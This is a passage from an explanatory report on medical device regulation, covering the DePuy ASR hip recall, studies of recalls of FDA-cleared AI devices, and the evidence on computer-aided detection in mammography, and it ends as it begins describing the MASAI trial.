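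Two more clearances followed. The first, in January 2008, added a cup with spikes to grip the bone, according to the file Innolitics hosts as *DEPUY ASR 300 ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*. The second, in July 2008, added larger sizes. For that clearance, DePuy listed seven predicates, including the two earlier ASR cups. It submitted no clinical data and stated that the larger cups raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness, according to Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*. Ardaugh and colleagues date the XL's clearance to July 2008, but by then DePuy had been allowed to sell most sizes of the hip in the United States for almost three years.

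Ardaugh and colleagues used FDA files to trace the XL's chain of predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cup components and 15 heads and sleeves. The chain led to three metal hips in use before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. The researchers, quoted in RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), said makers had discontinued all three long before because patients needed repeat operations far more often than with other hips. The three still counted as valid predicates because neither the FDA nor a court had forced them off the market.

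An earlier submission for a related implant, Wright Medical's metal hip, did include patient data. According to a summary by Innolitics, the company reported that the share of implants still in place after two years was no worse than in an older group of metal-on-metal hips. The comparison did not show whether either metal hip lasted as long as one with a plastic cup.

When each new model is compared only with the one before it, safety can decline substantially without any comparison detecting it. Suppose 3% of patients with one hip implant need a repeat operation within five years, and each new model's rate is a tenth higher than the previous model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first increase, from 3.0% to 3.3%, a trial would need about 53,000 patients in each group. By the eighth new model, the rate has more than doubled, to 6.4% (3% × 1.1⁸). A trial comparing that model with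 the original would need only about 600 patients per group, but a 510(k) review doesn't require that comparison if the maker cites the seventh model.

The ASR XL also combined features from different predicates. Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled something already cleared, but no earlier device had all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". Reviewing the features separately can miss faults that arise from combining them. For instance, large balls are less likely to slip out of the cup, but the surgeon John Nolan told Cohen that they led to corrosion where the ball meets the stem. A reviewer who checked the ball's and the stem's records separately might find nothing wrong with either.

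### What a trial might have found

The FDA did require DePuy to apply for PMA and test the resurfacing version on patients, because it regarded resurfacing as a new technique. Nargol took part in the trial and reported that some patients had broken the neck of the thigh bone, just below the metal cap. A French health agency later put the fracture rate in the two-year study at 4.9%, while experienced surgeons should see no more than 1% a year. The FDA sent DePuy detailed questions, and the company eventually withdrew its application.

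This trial gave the FDA good reason to hesitate because some patients broke the neck of the thigh bone. Patients with an XL can't have that fracture because the surgeon has removed the neck. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a similar study of the XL would have revealed the metal wear.

The Australian figures are better evidence. Ardaugh and colleagues note that the registry's excess of repeat operations for the ASR became evident after nine months and then grew sharply. Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), told Cohen that trials before sale may be too small and too short to find such problems. Recruiting enough patients would not have been a serious obstacle for the ASR. About 2% of hip implants are expected to need replacing within two years, and the registry's early figure for the ASR was 5.16%. A trial with about 540 patients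 in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but it would have to run for two years, which is longer than usual for the main trial of a high-risk device.

### How registries found the fault

A joint registry is a national list of artificial joints. Hospitals record the patient, the joint and the exact implant for each operation, and they also record any revision, which is a later operation to replace part of the implant. Staff match each revision to the original operation, so they know how many patients received each model and how many of them had a revision. Adverse event reports don't show how many patients received each model.

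Counting revisions also measures failure the same way for every implant model. Graves called revision an "unambiguous end point". The count leaves out patients who live with a painful hip, but hospitals will seldom disagree about whether a revision took place.

Patients join the registry at different times, so analysts cannot simply divide revisions by implants. In *Five year results of the ASR XL Acetabular System*, the Australian registry's analysis of the ASR, they used the Kaplan-Meier method, which works out the risk in each period among the hips still under observation:

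share revised = 1 − (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

Here *n* is the number of hips at risk in a period and *d* is the number revised during it. Suppose surgeons revise 20 of 1,000 hips in their first year. Only 500 of the hips are old enough to have a second year of data, and surgeons revise 15 of those during that year. The two-year revision rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%. Dividing all 35 revisions by 1,000 would give 3.5% and make a new implant look safer than it is.

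The Australian registry compares each model with others of its type. It calls a model an outlier if its revision rate is more than twice that of the rest combined and the difference is statistically significant. The ASR easily exceeded that threshold. Graves reported that 13.6% of XL hips had been revised within six years, and that after the first 18 months their hazard of revision was 4.92 times that of the comparison group.

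Britain had a registry too, but the problem took longer to show up there. Hospitals did not have to report every operation until 2011, and the annual report could be up to a year out of date. Speakers at the NHS Implant Analysis Service conference also described "camouflage", in which good versions of a product hide a bad one. The registry at first reported a 2.29% failure rate for another DePuy hip, the Corail Pinnacle, because it pooled three combinations of materials. The metal-on-metal version stood out only when analysts separated them.

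Registries can also understate the harm. Nargol's hospital found that 49% of its ASR hips had failed after six years, more than three times the Australian figure for the XL. His team was looking for damage, and *Framing the failure of medical implants* notes that blood tests can suggest a hip is failing before the patient feels pain. A year after the recall, Johnson & Johnson estimated internally that 37% would fail within 4.6 years, according to BioSpace's *Johnson & Johnson Study Predicted 37% Hip-Failure Rate*. A DePuy spokeswoman replied that the analysis was based on a small set of data.

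### From the first signal to the recall

The Australian registry first published concerns about the resurfacing version in its 2006 report, about four years before the worldwide recall. It named that version an outlier in 2007 and added the XL in September 2008. Surgeons outside Australia could still implant the XL for another 23 months.

DePuy spent much of this time disputing the evidence. The registry warned the company and Australian regulators 17 times between 2007 and 2009, according to a presentation by Graves that Cohen cites. DePuy told surgeons to take care with the angle of the cup, questioned the registry's definition of a revision, and circulated a paper by one of the ASR's designers arguing that the figures did not account for surgeons' learning curve.

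That last objection was reasonable, since a new technique often goes badly at first, but the registry found that surgeons who did many of the operations had the same failure rate as those who did few. DePuy had similar evidence by 2007, when one of its engineers presented two-year results from patients whose surgeons had helped design the implant. Metal levels in the blood were markedly raised in 30% of the women and 7.5% of the men, but the engineer still blamed surgical technique.

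Regulators mostly left the decision to the company. In July 2008, a year after the registry identified the resurfacing version as an outlier, the FDA cleared the larger XL cups. In April 2010, the North Tees team told the MHRA that 15% of its ASR patients had needed revision within five years. Nargol said officials replied that they would be sued if they banned the implant, while the MHRA said the threat of legal action would never influence it. Rather than ban the implant, the agency issued an alert about all metal-on-metal hips.

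Many Australian surgeons had stopped using the ASR by December 2009, when DePuy withdrew it there and cited declining demand. The company planned to phase it out elsewhere by the end of 2010, also for commercial reasons. After the British registry's data showed five-year revision rates of about 12% for the resurfacing version and 13% for the XL, DePuy announced the worldwide recall, as Healio (2010) reported. The XL's rate was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined.

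DePuy maintains that it recalled the ASR at the appropriate time, and that earlier data had shown revision rates similar to those of other large metal-on-metal hips. Other such hips also performed poorly, but Graves found that the ASR performed worse than the rest. The FDA gave the cause of the recall as "Device Design" in *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011). It graded the recall Class II, a moderate rating, but DePuy settled lawsuits over the ASR for more than $4 billion, according to the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons.

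### What carries over to software

Software makers can build the same kind of chain. If each new bleeding detector misses slightly more small bleeds than the last, and each maker cites the latest product as its predicate, every comparison may look acceptable while the newest detector falls well behind the first. A maker can also combine one product's method of finding bleeds with another's method of reordering the radiologist's queue. Each may have worked well on its own, but together they could move a scan with a missed bleed to the back of the queue. And if hospitals run several versions of a program under one name, the poor performance of one version can be hidden among the others.

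Correcting a fault is far easier in software than in an implant. After the recall, ASR patients still had the implant in their bodies. DePuy advised check-ups at least once a year for five years, and replacing a hip meant another major operation with a higher risk of failure. A software company can often send a corrected version to every hospital within days, although that doesn't help patients whose bleeds the old version missed.

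Faults in an AI product may be harder to find than faults in the ASR hip implant. Patients whose ASR failed went back to surgeons, who recorded the revision surgery and the name of the implant. A bleed missed by an AI product often leaves no such record, so a registry for AI would need to count something other than repeat operations.

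## Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Researchers have looked for failures of AI programs in the FDA's recall database, because these failures don't lead to repeat operations that they could count. The agency had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices by September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). A widely reported study of 950 of these devices found that makers had recalled 60.

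The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices includes more than programs that read scans. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a quarter of the devices on the list in August 2024 combined software with hardware. One example is a Siemens PET/CT scanner with an AI feature that corrects for the patient's breathing. If Siemens recalled that scanner because of a loose bolt, researchers would count that as a recall of an AI device.

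### Sixty recalled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 search of the recall database for all 950 devices then on the list. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events among them. The paper counts each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single recall covering three models counts as three.

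The study grouped the recall events by the cause the manufacturer gave. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events and about 935,000 units, and delays or loss of function for 44 events and about 756,000 units. Physical hazards accounted for 14 events and biochemical hazards for 13. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

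Lee and colleagues used the Kaplan-Meier method, as the hip registries do, to estimate that 96.6% of AI devices had no recall within one year, 93.5% within three years and 91.8% within five.

In a logistic regression, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds are the chance that a device has a recall divided by the chance that it doesn't. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones (2.4 to 14.6). The model adjusted each figure for the other feature, medical specialty, and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020.

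Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon, and call for more research. But public companies may also have more recalls because more hospitals use their products, which reveals more faults. Public companies accounted for 98.7% of recalled units, so their average recall covered nearly seven times as many units as a private company's.

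### A misreported comparison

Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recall events (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, and described this share of recalls as about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. About 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall of any kind in that time, and a recall can be a software patch. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) reported the share of recalls correctly but then mistakenly called it about twice the recall rate of similar devices. Gizmodo's *The Last ‘Person’ You Want Handling Your Surgery Is a Hallucinating Robot* wrongly reported that 43% of AI devices had problems serious enough to take them off the market within a year.

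AI devices appear to be recalled at close to the usual rate, not twice as often. Five years after clearance, 8.2% of them had been recalled. Dubin and colleagues found that 12.6% of all cleared devices had been recalled after nine years, or about 7% after five if recalls arrive at a steady rate. About three-quarters of AI devices belong to radiology, where recalls are more common than average anyway.

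The share of early recalls is also large partly because many of the AI devices were new. If recalls arrive at a steady rate, a device that has been on sale for 18 months will have had two-thirds of its recalls in the first year, while one on sale for six years will have had a sixth. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 691 devices on the FDA's list in July 2023, so over a quarter of the 950 were added less than 18 months before Lee and colleagues did their search. Dubin and colleagues, by contrast, had followed every device for at least two years.

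The studies also counted recalls differently. Dubin and colleagues treated recalls of a device on the same day as one recall, whereas Lee and colleagues counted each recall number separately. A single product with several recalls can therefore shift the percentages. Lee and colleagues' chart of recall timing includes a column for recalls that began before the device was cleared, which may have started with an older version of the product.

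The Kaplan-Meier estimates, which allow for differences in follow-up, show that first recalls tend to come early. About 3.4% of AI devices had one in the first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. This could mean that clearance misses faults that soon become obvious in use, as Lee and colleagues suggest. The pattern doesn't show that AI devices are worse than others in this respect, because Dubin and colleagues don't give the same yearly figures.

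### A second study with a weaker result

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. Ren and colleagues concluded that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled.

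The evidence linking missing information to a higher hazard is fairly weak. The hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) of 0.84 to 3.52. The hazard when information is missing could therefore be anywhere from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Ren and colleagues counted a feature as increasing risk if the estimated probability that its hazard ratio was above 1 was at least 80%. An interval wholly above 1 would require a probability of at least 97.5%.

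The ratio applies to 180 devices whose public FDA documents didn't specify whether the maker had done a clinical study, not to the 218 whose documents stated that there had been none. Recall rates were 7.2% for the 180 devices, 7.8% for the 218 and 2.6% for the 505 with a reported study.

The two groups without a reported study had a combined 30 recalls among 398 devices. Compared with devices that had a study, their odds ratio for recall is 3.1, close to Lee and colleagues' 2.8. The raw data in the two studies agree fairly well, so most of the disagreement comes from the analysis.

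| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 | 43 of 903 |
| Recalls included up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Meaning of missing evidence | No validation reported in the FDA summary | No information on whether a study took place; "no study" is a separate category |
| Outcome | Any recall | Time to recall |
| Adjusted for hardware | No | Yes |
| Adjusted for problems reported after sale | No | Yes |
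| Result for missing evidence | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

The studies also matched recalls to devices differently. Lee and colleagues had only 47 more devices and about three more months of data, which is unlikely to explain why they found 17 more recalled devices. They paired recall numbers with devices and may have picked up recalls of whole product families. Ren and colleagues used the recall data that Windecker and colleagues had collected from the FDA's website.

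Hardware was the strongest predictor of recall in Ren and colleagues' model. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so some of the risk they attribute to missing validation may come from hardware instead.

Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model includes problems reported after a device went on sale, using FDA adverse event reports and the safety notices that companies publish in Europe. If an untested program gives wrong results, hospitals may report them and the maker may then recall the program. The reports are a step between poor testing and the recall, so adjusting for them hides part of the effect of poor testing. The model also pulls weak associations towards zero. This is sensible with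 more than 30 variables and only 43 recalled devices, but it means the true hazard ratio could well be higher than 1.39.

### What makers had tested

Both studies relied on the documents that the FDA publishes when it authorises a device. Windecker and colleagues found that these documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices (55.9%). Of these studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised trials. The documents didn't state the design of the other 259. Fewer than a third of the studies had results by sex, and fewer than a quarter had results by age.

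Lin and colleagues looked at the same kind of document for the 691 devices on the July 2023 list. Among devices whose makers reported the number of test participants, the median was 300, which is a small sample for measuring accuracy. If 150 participants have the condition and the program flags 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 84% to 94%.

Only 24% of the summaries reported sensitivity, and only 22% reported specificity. Some AI devices don't need either figure, because they sharpen images rather than make diagnoses. But a hospital that wanted to check whether its device was as sensitive as the maker had found would often have no official public figure to compare with.

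Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues extended the count to December 2025 in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. These are minimum figures, because the researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's own pages, and Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 prospective or randomised studies among fewer devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that the FDA's oversight was poor.

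Classifying validation studies takes some judgement. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, people who classified them from the summaries agreed with each other about 91% of the time. If classification errors are random, they will tend to make any link between testing and recalls look weaker than it is.

### Predicates without AI

A new AI device can rely on its predicate's record for support. A 2023 study by Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger in *The Lancet Digital Health* examined the predicate networks behind cleared AI devices. According to Lin and colleagues, a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) originate from devices without AI.

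An older program might measure an artery's width by detecting a fixed change in brightness at its edge, and a company might replace that rule with a neural network trained on thousands of scans. The safety question is the same for both programs, so the FDA may accept the older one as a predicate and ask for data on the new one's accuracy.

The older program's years of use may show that doctors find the measurement helpful, but they are of little use in predicting when the network will make mistakes. An engineer can often work out from a fixed rule which scans it will fail on, such as very grainy ones. A network, however, may fail on images from a scanner missing from its training data, and nobody may know until a hospital with that scanner buys the program. The case for the new device therefore depends almost entirely on the maker's own tests.

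Everhart, who led one of the 2023 studies of recalled predicates, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach was inadequate for ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective. A spokesman for the US health department replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product. Recall studies have not yet helped to settle this disagreement, since neither Lee and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues compared AI devices that had AI predicates with those that didn't.

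### What went wrong

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examines the root causes of 162 recalls among 878 AI devices cleared through 510(k) between 1997 and March 2024. Manufacturers identified most of these causes in their own investigations.

Software design caused 68 recalls (42%) and device design caused 13 (8%), together half of the total. Flaws in the design of the manufacturing process and failures to control that process caused 11 recalls each. In 37 cases (23%), the company was still investigating the cause.

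Software design caused only 7% of recalls among other 510(k) devices, but many of those devices contain no software. Chen and colleagues therefore made a second comparison with software-related recalls, 32% of which were caused by software design. They selected these recalls partly by searching for the word "software" in the recorded cause, so the group was bound to contain many software faults. The second comparison is therefore a poor guide to whether AI programs have more design faults than other programs.

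Recalls caused by changes, such as a faulty update, made up 7% of AI recalls, compared with 5% in each of the other groups. With only 162 AI recalls, the difference amounts to about three recalls.

"Software design" could mean a neural network that misses tumours or an ordinary bug in the program that displays its results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA's database has too little detail on software faults. Lin and colleagues give more detail, with an example of the fault for each of the 40 recalled devices in their sample. One program could open a different patient's scan during a comparison, and another logged the same blood glucose reading twice. Two devices had a faulty lock that prevented scanning, and two more had a lubricating grease that could leave marks on images of the head. One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls.

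Only one of the 40 examples, a program recalled for low sensitivity, clearly involves an AI product that was less accurate than it should have been. A few others might, including one recalled for incorrect measurements. Diagnostic or measurement errors can include faults outside the AI model, so this count doesn't necessarily conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that most recall events involved such errors. For example, if a program flips an image from left to right, a doctor may make the wrong diagnosis even though the model read the scan correctly.

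In their summary, Ren and colleagues name yet another main cause of recalls, problems with how people used the devices. Such problems appeared in the reports for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, slightly more than for any other type of problem. Yet Chen and colleagues found that makers gave "use error" as the root cause of only two of 162 recalls. A report of misuse may be unrelated to the fault for which the maker later recalled the device. Ren and colleagues found no matching report for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

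### Would testing have prevented the recalls?

Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". Dai suggested withdrawing a clearance after five years if the maker still had no public evidence that the device worked.

Dai also pointed out that the vast majority of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials, but the same is true of devices that were never recalled. In Windecker and colleagues' data, 4 of the 43 recalled devices (9%) had a study identified as prospective or randomised, compared with 49 of the other 860 (6%).

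Breaking down the same data by type of study makes the causal claim look doubtful:

| Evidence reported at clearance | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective or randomised study | 53 | 4 (7.5%) |
| Retrospective study | 193 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Study of unstated design | 259 | 8 (3.1%) |
| No study, or no information | 398 | 30 (7.5%) |

Devices tested prospectively on patients had the same recall rate as devices with no reported study, while devices tested on existing data had almost no recalls. Four recalls are too few to show that prospective studies don't help. The FDA may also have asked for prospective studies of riskier devices, which would hide any benefit.

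The low recall rate for devices tested in retrospective studies may have more to do with the type of product than with the testing. A company can test scan-reading software on stored images, but it can't test a new scanner that way. Retrospective studies are therefore probably most common for standalone software, which is seldom recalled.

Hardware is unlikely to explain the whole gap in recalls between devices with and without a reported study. About 54% of the devices without a study would have to include hardware, compared with 5% of those with one, and the real difference is probably smaller. But hardware could account for much of the gap, and differences between makers might account for more. A company that pays for a clinical study may also employ more software testers and keep better records, so it might have had fewer recalls even without the study.

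*PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) describes a model that estimates, at clearance, a device's risk of recall. The number of patients in the device's clinical trials was the most influential factor. The paper presents this as agreement between two independent methods, but the model was trained on Lee and colleagues' data, so it would have picked up the same pattern whatever the cause. The model might still help regulators decide which devices to watch.

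The faults themselves are stronger evidence against the claim. Running a program on 300 stored scans would not reveal a faulty lock or grease that marks images. It might also miss a fault that opens the wrong patient's scan, because testers often feed images straight into the program, bypassing the hospital's computer system. A prospective study in a working hospital would be more likely to catch such faults, if they happened often enough to appear during the study.

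Validation might have prevented a few of these recalls, particularly those for low sensitivity or incorrect measurements. But its main purpose is to measure accuracy, and poor accuracy may not lead to a recall. Even a perfect study of recalls could therefore miss most of the benefit of validation that had kept inaccurate programs out of hospitals.

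## Computer-aided detection in mammography

Researchers have directly measured how well radiologists perform with breast-screening software in ordinary use, so they did not need recalls as a proxy. In 1998 the FDA approved the first software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), and American clinics adopted it widely. Researchers then matched mammograms to cancer registries, which list new diagnoses, so they could count the cancers that radiologists missed as well as those they found.

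### The evidence for approval

The first product was the ImageChecker M1000, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database shows that the agency received the application in December 1997 and approved it on 26 June 1998. PMA is stricter than 510(k) clearance and does not depend on a predicate, so the ImageChecker's record is relevant to premarket evidence in general, not just the 510(k) standard. A rival product, Second Look, also went through PMA, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002).

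Mammograms were on film at the time. The radiologist first read the film as usual and then switched on the ImageChecker, which had scanned the same film with a laser and searched it for signs of cancer. Monitors showed the images with markers on the suspicious areas. The radiologist went back to those areas on the film and decided whether any needed further tests.

The ImageChecker was meant to catch cancers that radiologists overlooked. When it announced the approval, the FDA (1998) estimated that screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found. About half of those 20 had visible signs that the radiologist overlooked, and the other half looked benign. The agency reported that the software helped radiologists detect almost 88 in 100 cancers, up from about 80. The manufacturer's studies covered more than 40,000 mammograms, and the FDA's outside advisers endorsed the product unanimously,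 according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

This evidence was less direct than the figure of 88 suggests. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes the early supporting studies as laboratory work that measured whether programs marked the cancers on selected mammograms. The ImageChecker's labelling was also cautious. One version claimed that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, the software "could result in" early detection of another 30,500. According to beudamed's copy of the FDA record, *P970058 S012*, the agency approved a new claim in February 2002, for earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of the cancers found in women with a recent prior mammogram. Both claims describe what radiologists could find if they acted on the right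 marks.

### How insurance payment spread the software

In 2000 Congress told Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to pay more for mammograms that used new technology. From April 2001 a clinic could receive up to $15 extra for converting a screening film to digital form and analysing it with software, according to the Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001). This added about 22% to the ordinary limit of $69.23 for a screening mammogram. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) reported that the payment for using the software had reached $19.13 by March 2003.

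Radiologists used computer-aided detection software for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. Medicare payments encouraged this growth, and the switch from film to digital machines, which made the software easier to use, probably did too. Medicare paid for each examination whether or not the software's marks helped anyone, so clinics had little financial reason to check whether they did. Lehman and colleagues estimated that the software cost the US health system more than $400 million a year.

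### Clinics before and after adoption

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of the software in clinical use. It covered 429,345 screening mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted the ImageChecker during that time, so the researchers could compare those clinics' results before and after adoption, and use the other 36 as controls. They counted a cancer as missed if it was diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that the radiologist had judged normal.

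After adopting computer-aided detection, radiologists called back 13.2% of women for more tests, up from 10.1%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers they found barely changed. Fenton's team estimated that finding one additional cancer with the software would mean calling back about 157 more women and performing 15 more biopsies.

The evidence that false alarms increased is fairly convincing. The seven clinics' specificity was slightly higher than that of the other clinics before adoption (90.2% vs. 89.2%) and clearly lower afterwards (87.2%). Clinics with unusual results often drift back towards the average, but that alone would not explain why these fell below it. The researchers also got similar results when they left out each clinic's first three months with the software. Still, something they did not measure may also have changed at the seven clinics.

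The study provides much weaker evidence about missed cancers, because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. After adjustment, the odds of detecting a cancer were 1.46 times as high with the software (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 2.63). The improvement that the FDA had reported, from 80% to 88%, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8, which Fenton's data could not rule out.

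Other researchers disagreed about the benefit. A 2008 study of 231,221 mammograms, led by the radiologist Gromet, found that the software made a single reader more sensitive with only a small increase in callbacks, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. But the study relied on historical controls, so other changes over time could have affected the result. A review of ten studies, published the same year, found more callbacks and no significant increase in cancers detected. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a 2011 study that again found lower specificity and no gain in sensitivity. In that study, the invasive tumours that radiologists found with the software were no smaller or less advanced than those found without it.

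### Readings with and without the software

The early studies may have underrated the software because they tested it on film, which clinics were about to abandon, and with radiologists who were still learning to use it. Lehman and colleagues tested this possibility with digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 with the software and 129,807 without it.

| | Fenton: before adoption | Fenton: after adoption | Lehman: without software | Lehman: with software |
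|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Mammograms leading to a callback | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Of these, DCIS | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

Lehman and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy, even after excluding each radiologist's first year with the software. Their larger study also set a tighter limit on any benefit. The adjusted odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.10. If sensitivity without the software is 87.3%, the top of that interval would mean a gain of only about one percentage point. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with an improvement like the one the FDA had reported.

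Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), shown in the last row of the table, was the one type of cancer that radiologists tended to find more often with the software. In DCIS, the abnormal cells are still inside a milk duct, and some cases would never become dangerous. The programs were good at marking calcifications, the tiny mineral deposits that often accompany DCIS. Finding more DCIS might prevent some invasive cancers, but it also means treating some women whose DCIS would never have harmed them.

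Radiologists who use the software may differ from those who don't, so Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. The confidence interval only just excludes no difference, and the researchers advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. Radiologists may also have chosen to use the software for harder cases.

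Sensitivity can also understate the value of finding cancers early. Suppose radiologists find 80 cancers and another 20 appear within a year, so sensitivity is 80%. Software then helps them find five more that would otherwise have appeared 18 months later. Sensitivity rises only to 81% (85 of 105), because the five were not in the original count of missed cancers. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms does not have this problem, and in both studies it was almost the same with and without the software.

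### From marks to decisions

A mark helps a patient only if the radiologist would have missed the cancer and now acts on the mark. Let *S* be the radiologist's sensitivity without the software, *m* the share of missed cancers that the software marks, and *a* the share of those marks that the radiologist acts on. Some radiologists may also search less carefully because they expect the software to help, so let *d* be the share of previously detected cancers that they now overlook. Then:

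sensitivity with software = *S* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *S*) × *m* × *a*

If *S* is 80% and the software marks 40% of the missed cancers, a radiologist who acts on all of those marks reaches 88%, the figure the FDA reported. A radiologist who acts on half of them reaches 84%. If that radiologist also overlooks 5% of the cancers that an unaided search would have caught, sensitivity falls back to the unaided 80%. A laboratory test of the software measures *m* but not *a* or *d*.

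Acting on the right marks is hard because nearly all marks are false. Lehman and colleagues calculated that if the software raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would reveal about one additional cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who ignored every mark would almost always be right. Acting on just 1% of the false marks could mean calling back 20 to 40 more women per 1,000, compared with an increase of 31 in Fenton's study.

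Much of this difficulty does not appear in test sets. If half the mammograms in a set show cancer, a radiologist soon learns that marks are worth attention. In Lehman's data, only about five mammograms in 1,000 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year, so a radiologist might see hundreds of false marks before one that pointed to a cancer.

Specificity fell in Fenton's study but not in Lehman's, possibly because radiologists had learned to ignore most of the software's marks by the time of Lehman's study. Ignoring them would prevent false alarms but also lose much of the software's benefit. In a reader study that Lehman and colleagues cite, the marks had no overall influence on radiologists' decisions. Newer software may also have produced fewer false marks.

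There is also some evidence for the loss of attention. Another reader study found that radiologists were less likely to judge a visible, noncalcified lesion abnormal when the software had not marked it. The instructions to read the film first were supposed to prevent this. Fenton's team knew only which clinics had the software in a given month, so it could not tell how closely radiologists followed those instructions.

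### Why such a failure need not lead to a recall

A recall deals with a violation of FDA law, and neither study found one. The ImageChecker did what the FDA had approved it to do, which was to mark areas for a second look. Even the claims about finding cancer earlier described only what the software "could" do, so disappointing results in clinics did not contradict the label.

Individual clinics would also have struggled to notice the problem. A woman called back unnecessarily would usually learn that she was healthy, and might never know that software had played a part. The extra false alarms became clear only when researchers compared tens of thousands of mammograms. Studies that use product recalls to measure safety would count a product like this as a success unless an unrelated fault led to a recall.

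In February 2020 the FDA moved this type of software from Class III to Class II, which lets new products use the 510(k) route. Its current rule, which Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* reproduces, requires test results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". This addresses part of the problem, because the radiologist's accuracy must improve. But a maker may meet the requirement with a reader study, in which radiologists interpret stored images. These studies often use image sets with many cancers, and the decisions affect no patients, so radiologists may respond to the software's marks differently than they would in a clinic.

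### The Swedish randomised trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested newer software on women attending Sweden's national screening programme. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the software as Transpara, a neural network made by ScreenPoint Medical. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

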